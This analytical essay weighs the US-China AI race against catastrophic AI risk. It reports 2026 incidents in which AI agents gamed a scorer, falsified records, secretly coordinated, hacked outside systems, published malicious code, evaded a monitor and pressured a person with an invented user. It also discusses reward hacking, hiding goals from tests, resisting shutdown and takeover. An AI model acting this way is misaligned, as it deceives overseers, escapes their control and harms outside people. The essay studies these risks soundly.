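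Chinese developers have released many of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, compares the gap between these models and the frontier to a rubber band, because it stretches when a leading company releases a new model and closes again within months. One reason it closes is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Nobody outside those companies knows how much distillation helped them. It probably does more to shorten an American lead than to create a Chinese one, since a company that learns from a stronger model needs its own research to surpass it.

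Computing power is harder to copy. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much heat the site could remove, and so how much electricity its computers could use. They then used sales records to estimate which chips Huawei had installed. They estimated that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of measurement. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much. The Horinger estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

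Wang puts the United States' total advantage over China in computing power at about seven to one, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one. China's shortage of good chips seems likely to continue. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and think it unlikely to catch up by 2030. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-speed memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's, because Nvidia would by then get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte.

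China's one big advantage is electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a huge expansion of Chinese power generation that could help narrow the gap. Cheap power lets a company run more chips, including inefficient ones, but only if it has the chips. Parrack considers another objection, that China's government might pool the country's computing power in one project while American companies kept competing with each other. Simple arithmetic suggests that pooling would not be enough. If four American companies shared a nine-to-one advantage equally, each would have more than twice as much computing power as all of China. Pooling would also take computing power away from every other Chinese user.

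At today's pace of progress, a lead of six or nine months may be too short to matter much, but advocates of racing expect the pace to increase. If AI systems did most of the research and progress became ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace. But that speed-up would depend on computing power, because more chips can run more AI researchers and more of their experiments. China has fewer chips, so the speed-up that would make a short lead decisive would also make China less likely to gain one.

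On these figures, China is unlikely to reach AGI first by its own efforts within two or three years, yet people who expect AGI that soon are often the most alarmed about China. Someone who expects AGI in the late 2030s has more reason to worry, because China would have had time to build its own chips. The main exception is theft. Rendall and colleagues note the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. A stolen model would let China skip the research, though it would still need the chips to run the model on a large scale.

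### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

A determined national effort to reach superintelligence first would make China more likely to take the lead, though it could do so without one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, denies that China is making such an effort. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, he adds that the existing race to AGI is mainly among American companies.

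Chinese policy documents give this some support. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It concentrates on applications that could help the economy and ease the problems of an ageing population. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which spread through an economy, rather than to a weapon that one country gets first. The Chinese term for AGI is also closer to "general-purpose AI", which sounds less momentous. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, developers there are competing in other ways because of both Beijing's priorities and the constraints on the industry. Kyle Chan, a Brookings analyst quoted by Transformer, lists efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines as areas of competition.

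Official documents are weak evidence about secret intentions. American economic plans, for example, would not have revealed the Manhattan Project. The Chinese government's use of money and chips is better evidence. A state-led rush to AGI would need to concentrate a lot of computing power, and Transformer found no concerted move to do that. Beijing has also discouraged Chinese companies from buying some Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to let them have, because it wants to build up its own chip industry. If it expected the decisive breakthrough within two years, it would probably have let them buy the chips.

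There is evidence on the other side, some of it recent. China's new five-year plan, released in March 2026, says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer rightly reads this as cautious, but the goal is now in the state's main planning document. Several Chinese companies state the goal outright. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain to arrive and was only a step towards superintelligence. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* asks whether this is technically plausible. If the claim is true, Chinese companies depend less on American hardware for frontier training than many Americans assume.

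All of this evidence is compatible. Some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and the state wants China to lead in AI, as it has said since 2017. But there is no good evidence that China has a crash programme to reach superintelligence first and use it for world domination. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls this version of the race a fiction. Beijing could start such a programme later, perhaps in response to an American one.

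### Who promoted the race, and what did they gain?

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim traced the history of the race narrative in *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), and Transformer's account draws on their work. The earliest example in that account is from 2017, when Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One of the officials later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

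In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) found the same theme in the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, where one speaker also warned against adopting regulations like China's. It is hard to argue both that regulation will hand victory to China and that China already regulates heavily.

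Defence contractors wanted the government to spend more on AI. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which prepares data for AI systems, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million deal with the Pentagon in 2022, and Palantir, a software company making the same argument, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Jacob Helberg was advising Palantir's chief executive while he sat on the commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI.

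By the mid-2020s companies were citing competition with China to argue for a wide range of policies. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 OpenAI sent the Trump administration proposals for its AI Action Plan. It warned of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" (quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*), mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the competition in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that American AI companies benefit from the arms-race story because it wins them government patronage. Aschenbrenner profited more directly, by starting a hedge fund soon after his essay appeared. The fund invests in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly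 manages more than $1.5 billion.

The claim about China may still be true. But a company that gains from fear of China has a reason to warn about China whether or not the danger is real, so its warning is very weak evidence either way. The claim can be checked against independent sources, such as satellite images, Chinese planning documents and people who have no stake in the answer.

People with no stake in the question are hard to find. Nvidia, which calls export controls "misguided", would like to sell more chips to China. Researchers and foundations worried about catastrophe helped bring about the Biden administration's chip restrictions. One of those foundations, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. An advocate with a stake may still be sincere. Anthropic gave up revenue in September 2025 when it stopped selling its models to Chinese-owned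 companies, which suggests that its leaders mean what they say about China, though they could still be mistaken.

The lobbying history is most useful for judging particular requests. Even if China is a dangerous rival, it doesn't follow that an AI company should be free to train on copyrighted books, or that a safety test in California would change which country leads in AI. A lobbyist who cites competition with China should have to show how much the policy would affect it.

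### Would a Chinese lead be much worse?

The Chinese state already uses AI for surveillance at home. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app from Xinjiang, the region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The system behind the app collected information about residents and flagged people for officers to investigate. Behaviour it treated as suspicious included using too much electricity and not socialising with neighbours. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) found that local governments across China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later unrest.

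Amodei fears that more advanced AI could make authoritarian rule permanent. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he points out that dictators today depend on soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance could remove that limit on their power. He names the Chinese Communist Party as his greatest concern because China has advanced AI, an authoritarian government and an existing surveillance state.

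This is a strong argument against giving the Party better tools, but a weaker argument that it matters who leads. Facial recognition doesn't need a frontier model, and the police in Xinjiang can use systems several years behind the best. If the United States stayed ahead for another decade, the Uyghurs would be no freer. The argument about the race depends on how China would treat other countries if it led.

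China has used economic pressure against other countries. After Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19 in 2020, Beijing restricted imports of Australian barley, wine and coal. Australia found other buyers for much of it, but the pressure might have been harder to resist if Australian hospitals and banks had been running on Chinese AI. The United States also uses its position in technology and finance against other governments, so Brazilians or Indonesians may see less of a contrast between the two countries than Americans do. Still, most people who care about political freedom would probably prefer to depend on a country where courts can block the government and voters can remove it.

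That preference is harder to justify as the imagined lead grows. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator inside the United States. Elections and courts restrain a president partly because officials and soldiers can refuse unlawful orders, and AI could weaken that restraint in the United States as well as in China. Amodei lists both democracies and AI companies among those who might abuse such power, though he ranks them below the Communist Party. The difference between a Chinese and an American lead is therefore clearest when the lead is moderate and the leader's institutions still work. If one government could do whatever it liked, much would depend on who was in office when it gained that power.

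All of this would matter very little if nobody could control a superintelligence. Some people who expect that outcome even see an advantage in China leading in AI, because the Communist Party is so anxious to keep power that it might be quicker to shut down a system that threatened it. But the party would have to hear about the problem in time. In the first weeks of the Covid outbreak, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the new disease. An engineer in a Chinese laboratory who noticed a model deceiving its developers might keep quiet for fear of similar treatment.

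## How strong is the case for putting catastrophe first?

People who put catastrophe first begin with how many people it could kill. About 8.2 billion people are alive today. If AI had one chance in a thousand of killing them all, the expected toll (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability) would be 8.2 million. A chatbot that contributed to 800 deaths a year, as in the earlier example, would take about ten thousand years to contribute to that many. Counting future generations as well makes the expected toll far larger, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

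Extinction would also be permanent. Americans could make cars safer after people had died in them, but Bostrom pointed out in a 2002 paper that trial and error doesn't work against an existential risk, because nobody would be left to learn from the error.

Multiplying a disaster's probability by its severity is not enough to rank risks, however, because anyone could invent a disaster with a probability of one in a trillion and make it terrible enough to outrank every real problem. Philosophers call a version of this puzzle Pascal's mugging. Delaying AI could also do harm. About 60 million people die each year, and if advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. On that made-up assumption, a year's delay would be worth it only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. The case for putting catastrophe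 first therefore requires a danger that is reasonably likely and that somebody can reduce. Whether AI poses such a danger depends on how it might kill people on that scale.

### The routes to catastrophe

Deliberate misuse is the easiest route to catastrophe to picture, since it takes only a dangerous person and a capable tool. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers had an AI system built to find medicines look for poisons instead. It produced thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than existing ones. A list of molecules is still far from a weapon, because someone has to make the substance and release it. The worry is that a chatbot could guide an amateur through those stages.

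As of September 2025, Chin knew of no credible claim that a model had suggested a previously unknown way to make a biological weapon (*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*). But people do try to misuse these systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse and cyber operations among seven kinds of activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

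A biological attack could plausibly kill millions, and so could a cyberattack that cut off power and water for long enough. Killing everyone is much harder. Few attackers want to die with their victims, and some people would probably survive even a terrible epidemic.

An AI system that had escaped human control might not share the attackers' wish to survive among other people. Even without hating anyone, it might kill people because they could switch it off, or because it had another use for the land and energy they depend on. Swoboda and colleagues describe this as the more prominent concern in the literature.

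Chin treats a gradual loss of control as a separate risk. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) explains how it could happen without any AI system rebelling. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did all of that work, governments and companies would have less reason to look after people, and voters and employees would have less power to make them. Each step could look sensible to the people taking it. The outcome could be existential even if nobody died. This risk is also very hard to forecast, because there may be no particular day when control passes from people to machines.

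### How a trained system could get the wrong goal

Developers train a large AI model by giving it tasks, grading the results and adjusting billions of numbers inside it so that whatever earned high grades becomes more likely. They don't write a goal into the model. The grades depend on what the model does, and different goals can lead to the same actions. For example, a model that aims to help its user and a model that aims for a high grade will behave identically as long as helping is the only way to get a high grade.

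Their behaviour diverges when the grading has a flaw. Suppose a developer asks a model to write a program and grades it with an automatic test. The model can write a program that works, or it can tamper with the test. If nobody notices the tampering, training makes it more likely next time. Researchers call such tampering reward hacking. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, discussed the problem in November 2026 at the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton warned that such training rewards a high score rather than real help.

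Training can also change more than the developer intended. BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI’s safety cracks widen* describes an experiment in which the researcher Owain Evans and his team gave a language model some narrow training, after which it praised dictators and offered malicious advice.

The next step in the argument is that most goals, whether proving theorems or selling shoes, are easier to achieve if a system keeps running, gains more computing power and stops people from changing its goal. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. A system could therefore resist being shut down without fearing death. If it can also recognise a test, it can behave well until the test is over, and further training may teach it to hide its goal instead of dropping it. According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano said in Toronto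 that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for.

For all this to end in catastrophe, the system would also have to be capable enough to defeat attempts to correct it. In most versions of the argument, it becomes that capable through the self-improvement that I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think the crucial role of AI coding agents in AI engineering may be an early stage of this. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that good ideas get harder to find, so self-improvement could slow down long before it produced a superintelligence.

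Each step is plausible, but all of them have to happen. Someone who gives each of five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at a 33% chance for all five. At 50% each, the chance falls to 3%.

### The incidents of July to September 2026

Until 2026 most of the evidence for unintended goals came from small cases, such as a single model altering a test. That July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that each work alone on a long task, to measure how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700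 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

The attack on Hugging Face began after a mistake left some of the test's tasks impossible. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and soon worked out how to produce the correct answers. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. They therefore set out to fool it, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. Others looked for ways to falsify the records of their work. About 7% of the records METR examined contained false entries, all small-scale.

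This resembles the theory quite closely. The agents pursued a passing grade in ways nobody had intended, and they found it useful to cooperate and to falsify records. But Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were trying to deceive grading software. Readers on the forum LessWrong highlighted an agent that judged the attack malicious and declined to take part.

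METR's account has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and didn't examine the company's safeguards or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. They left much of the reading to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable", and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

Anthropic searched its records and found four incidents, including one from January, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July the company called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had published malicious code in a public software library, and 15 outside systems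 had installed it. When Anthropic's researchers replayed the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The company now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", meaning interpreting evidence to justify continuing. Another model identified the company it was attacking as real but treated the attack as allowed because the company had the same name as the fictional target. A third stopped as soon as it identified its target as real. When the researchers replayed that episode too, the model usually kept going, so it may have stopped the first time only by chance.

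Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence. Two newer models also did better in a simulated version of one exercise, taking a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But the company's tests before release had given no warning of behaviour this severe, and one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

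The finding about hidden evidence doesn't cover every incident that summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute in August, in which testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the internet. According to Field, Christiano told the audience in Toronto that a Claude agent had lied to the person in charge of some software and invented a second user to pressure him. This appears to be the same incident.

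Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the OpenAI incident for METR, gave her personal view of it in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She wrote that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier to an AI takeover. She thought that within another six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could then recruit each new model and weaken the systems meant to detect them, until the company depended on the agents. She also acknowledged that the agents in the incident had not tried very hard to be sneaky.

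"Halfway" can only be an impression, since nobody knows how far away a takeover is. The incidents are good evidence for the early steps of the argument. Training produced agents that pursued a score in ways their developers had forbidden, and hundreds of them worked together to do so. But the agents' goals lasted only as long as the task, and in Anthropic's cases the company had turned off the protections it builds into its products. The incidents are almost no evidence for the last step, that an AI system could defeat people who had noticed it and were trying to stop it.

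### What does a 10% risk mean?

Several people inside the industry have estimated the probability of catastrophe. In November 2026 Christiano said that an AI takeover within the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He thought there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within the year if nobody slowed down, and that the risk of takeover was well above 10% if developers pressed ahead without precautions. Together, these figures imply that he would put the chance of takeover at 30% or more if superintelligence did arrive.

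In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports that Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said he was speaking as a private citizen. He had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and developers to make it safe. He changed his mind partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced hundreds of new mathematical results in about a month. A takeover need not kill everyone, but Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that he had warned in September that "most people could die".

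Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave his own estimate that month after a colleague resigned in protest. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). He considered the risk from current models low. He was worried about a future superintelligence that emerges from AI systems improving themselves, and said Anthropic had not yet found a way to align one, according to TMTPost's Chinese report *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*.

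These numbers express personal beliefs. When an insurer gives a house a 10% chance of flooding, the figure summarises what happened to many similar houses. No AI has ever taken over, so Christiano's 10% expresses how strongly he believes that one will. Normally people can check such beliefs against a forecaster's record, because about a tenth of the events to which a good forecaster gives 10% should happen. Nobody has a record of forecasting AI takeovers, and if Hubinger's fear came true, nobody would be left to check his forecast.

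In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026), the software engineer Jake Gold objects to numerical estimates because journalists hear "10%" from a senior researcher and assume it is an expert measurement, although no field has a record of predicting an existential catastrophe. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that Hinton has called his own estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years a gut feeling.

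Gold is right that the numbers sound more exact than they are. But a government that ignores the danger is also relying on a guess about how likely it is. Someone who calls a catastrophe "possible" may mean one in ten or one in a million, and a number shows which. Parts of the forecasts will also become testable, since by November 2027 everyone will know whether superintelligence arrived within the year covered by Christiano's forecast.

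Experts as a group are less alarmed. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked about an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. If AI progressed rapidly, the median expert gave this a 1% chance by 2030 and a 5% chance by 2050. If it progressed slowly, the chance by 2030 fell to 0.08%. People are bad at judging such small probabilities, so the last figure could easily be several times too high or too low. Even so, a 0.08% chance of losing 10% of humanity, or 820 million people, amounts to about 650,000 expected deaths. The argument from size can therefore hold even if Christiano's and Hubinger's estimates are much too high, provided that money and attention can reduce the risk.

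### AI as a normal technology

The most influential opposing view comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world, rather than to a separate species with plans of its own. They consider AI important but call it "normal" because they expect it to spread gradually, in ways that people and institutions shape.

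They separate three stages, which Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, illustrates with law firms. Creating a better language model is invention, turning it into a useful tool for legal research is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt it widely is diffusion. Diffusion depends on habits, training and rules, so it happens at a human pace. Under this scheme, hundreds of new theorems in a month are inventions, and we can't infer from them how soon a hospital or an army will hand its decisions to a machine.

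Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. Even a highly intelligent system can do little harm unless someone connects it to money, machinery or weapons, and organisations usually want evidence that a system is reliable before they do that. A system that would turn the world into paperclips because someone asked for paperclips would have failed at smaller jobs long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on defences outside the model to prevent misuse. A model can't distinguish a request for a persuasive advertising email from a request for a fraudulent one, but an email provider can filter out the fraud. They fear that treating AI as an impending superintelligence would lead governments to concentrate it in a few hands, which would create the vulnerability those governments wanted to avoid.

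In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor were puzzled that readers had come round to their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them. They asked how good the evidence for someone's opinion about the whole future of AI was if one product could change it. The same question applies to people who became alarmed after one startling month.

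Even so, events in 2026 weakened parts of this view. Slow diffusion gives society time to spot problems in products before many people use them, but the attack on Hugging Face began inside a developer's own tests. A takeover that started in an AI company, as Cotra imagines, wouldn't depend on hospitals and law firms adopting AI. The agents also gained power without anyone granting it, by obtaining access that nobody had meant them to have. Narayanan and Kapoor had also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In the experiments described earlier, AI beat professional canvassers at raising donations, although the sacrifice was small because people were giving away part of a £1 bonus.

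Blunter sceptical arguments have held up less well. El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025) argued that none of the phenomena behind the catastrophic scenarios had ever appeared: sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness and intractable lethal misalignment. Eight months later, AI agents were dividing up research on how to deceive a scorer and sacrificing their own results for the group, which is at least a limited form of strategy. His other two claims still hold, because people still direct the improvement of AI and no misaligned system is known to have killed anyone. He also cited shrinking annual gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, as a sign that progress was slowing. But scores on that test can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit.

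### Would people notice and stop it?

Other sceptics agree that AI could do terrible damage but say the danger comes from people who design it carelessly, trust it too much, misuse it or regulate it badly. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. On this account, society already has good reasons to reduce those failings. Doing so would also reduce the risk of extinction, so nobody needs to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence.

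The 2026 incidents fit this argument well. People wrote impossible tasks and left an internet connection open. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every bad decision counts as frailty, the claim that frailty causes disasters is trivially true and doesn't help anyone decide which failings to fix. Finding that out may require studying the scenarios that the argument dismisses. The incidents support this reply too. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real, because nobody had foreseen that combination. People also can't stop making mistakes altogether. Airlines assume that pilots will sometimes err and design aircraft to tolerate it, and a model that behaves well after its operators make a mistake would provide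 similar protection.

Another argument is that people would have chances to intervene. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, tamper-proof doomsday computer was "don't build one". Richards and colleagues (2023), whose essay Swoboda and colleagues analyse, argued that people would have later chances too. A superintelligence would at first need people to supply its electricity and chips, which would give it a reason to keep them alive. It could do without people only in a fully automated economy, and it couldn't fire weapons unless it had access to them. People could also switch it off. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?"

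OpenAI was unaware that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to the description of its technical report in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those agents were far less capable than a superintelligence, and they were barely trying to hide from people.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint would work once a superintelligence existed, because it could hack its way to resources, manipulate people and copy itself to many places. Fearon's complaint about Calvinball applies here too. In one of the lectures that Gibbs reported, Christiano gave a more specific version, in which a system that wanted to avoid a shutdown could recruit human allies and set its opponents against each other. If a government then took drastic action, ordinary people might not know whether they were seeing a dangerous AI or a government abusing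 its power. The AI would need to be good at politics, but it would not need any undiscovered technology.

Swoboda and colleagues find an earlier checkpoint more promising, before anyone builds such a system, but it requires developers to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. They note that no leading company joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. Governments can act quickly when they want to. On 12 June 2026 the United States suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, though only after their release. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training methods until they can protect those methods from theft, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. He told Patel that a pause would probably happen if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, but admitted that few people share his view.

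## Does racing China make catastrophe more likely, or does a lead buy time for safety?

People who oppose a pause usually say that China would not join it. This objection reflects a disagreement about how competition affects safety. Competitors may skip precautions to finish first, or a developer may be able to slow down and take precautions only if it has a comfortable lead. A small mathematical model allows for both effects.

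### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

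Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *μ* reflects how much capability matters. When *μ* is large, teams differ so much in capability that cutting corners rarely changes who wins.

If two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1 both choose complete safety, and neither knows its own capability or the other's, each wins half the time and always succeeds when it wins. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time. Nine in ten of those wins succeed, so its overall chance of success rises from 50% to 53.6%. The other team has the same reason to cut, and both keep cutting until they reach 0.5. A team that then cut to 0.4 would win more often but succeed only 23.8% of the time, compared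 with 25% if it stayed at 0.5. Both therefore stop at 0.5, where half of all races end in disaster and neither team is more likely to win than it was at the start.

Economists call such a resting point a Nash equilibrium, because no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. When nobody knows any capabilities, it lies at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which every team knows everyone's. With *μ* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

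| | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger, and in these examples extra teams always increase it. Surprisingly, information about the teams' capabilities increases it too. A team that learns it is weak has reason to gamble, and a strong team that sees a rival close behind has reason to drop precautions it would otherwise have kept. Outside these examples, more teams can reduce the danger, but only if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team with no need to gamble.

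When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 if *e* = 1, and 0.6 if *e* = 0.5. It can be this careful because the runner-up would have to take such large risks to overtake it that winning would not be worth it. The model therefore supports both people who want a lead and people who fear a race, since a close race is deadly and a large lead makes it much safer. But the more a team's rival dreads its victory, the larger the lead it needs to reach the same safety level, so Americans who tell Beijing that the winner will dominate the world forever make the American lead less useful.

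Armstrong and colleagues left out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer disaster to a rival's success. But that case may not be far-fetched. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the cold-war slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

Other omissions make the model too pessimistic. Its teams can't sign an agreement, no government regulates them, and a reckless team faces no consequences until the end. The model also assumes that the first team to finish takes the whole prize, which Fearon's and Ding's arguments about military and economic power give reason to doubt. The percentages are not forecasts, but the incentive to cut corners when a rival is close doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

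### Three dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers: being overtaken, triggering a war and losing control. Washington partly influences how likely China is to overtake the United States, because China may feel compelled to start racing if the idea of a race takes hold. China, which is now concentrating on factories and robots, would then be trying to reach superintelligence before the United States.

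War could start in several ways. Governments can't count an AI system's abilities as they count missiles and aircraft, so both sides might expect to win. One side could enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks. A country that was falling behind might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons, a step with a precedent in the Soviet "dead hand" system. A government that saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself might also attack before it was too late. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis which warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

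This danger is probably small for now. Rendall and colleagues admit that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But both reasons weaken as more governments take superintelligence seriously.

A race also makes loss of control more likely. It leaves less time, money and staff for safety research. It makes laboratories more secretive, so outsiders are less likely to spot a mistake. It can also leave the decision to go ahead to the least cautious developer, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If ten laboratories each judge independently whether a dangerous system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 65%.

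### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner thought a lead was the way to avoid that outcome. In a passage Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". In his view, the United States could use part of its lead for extra safety work at the critical moment and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. In May 2026 Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argued that democracies already had a substantial lead in computing power and mainly had to avoid wasting it.

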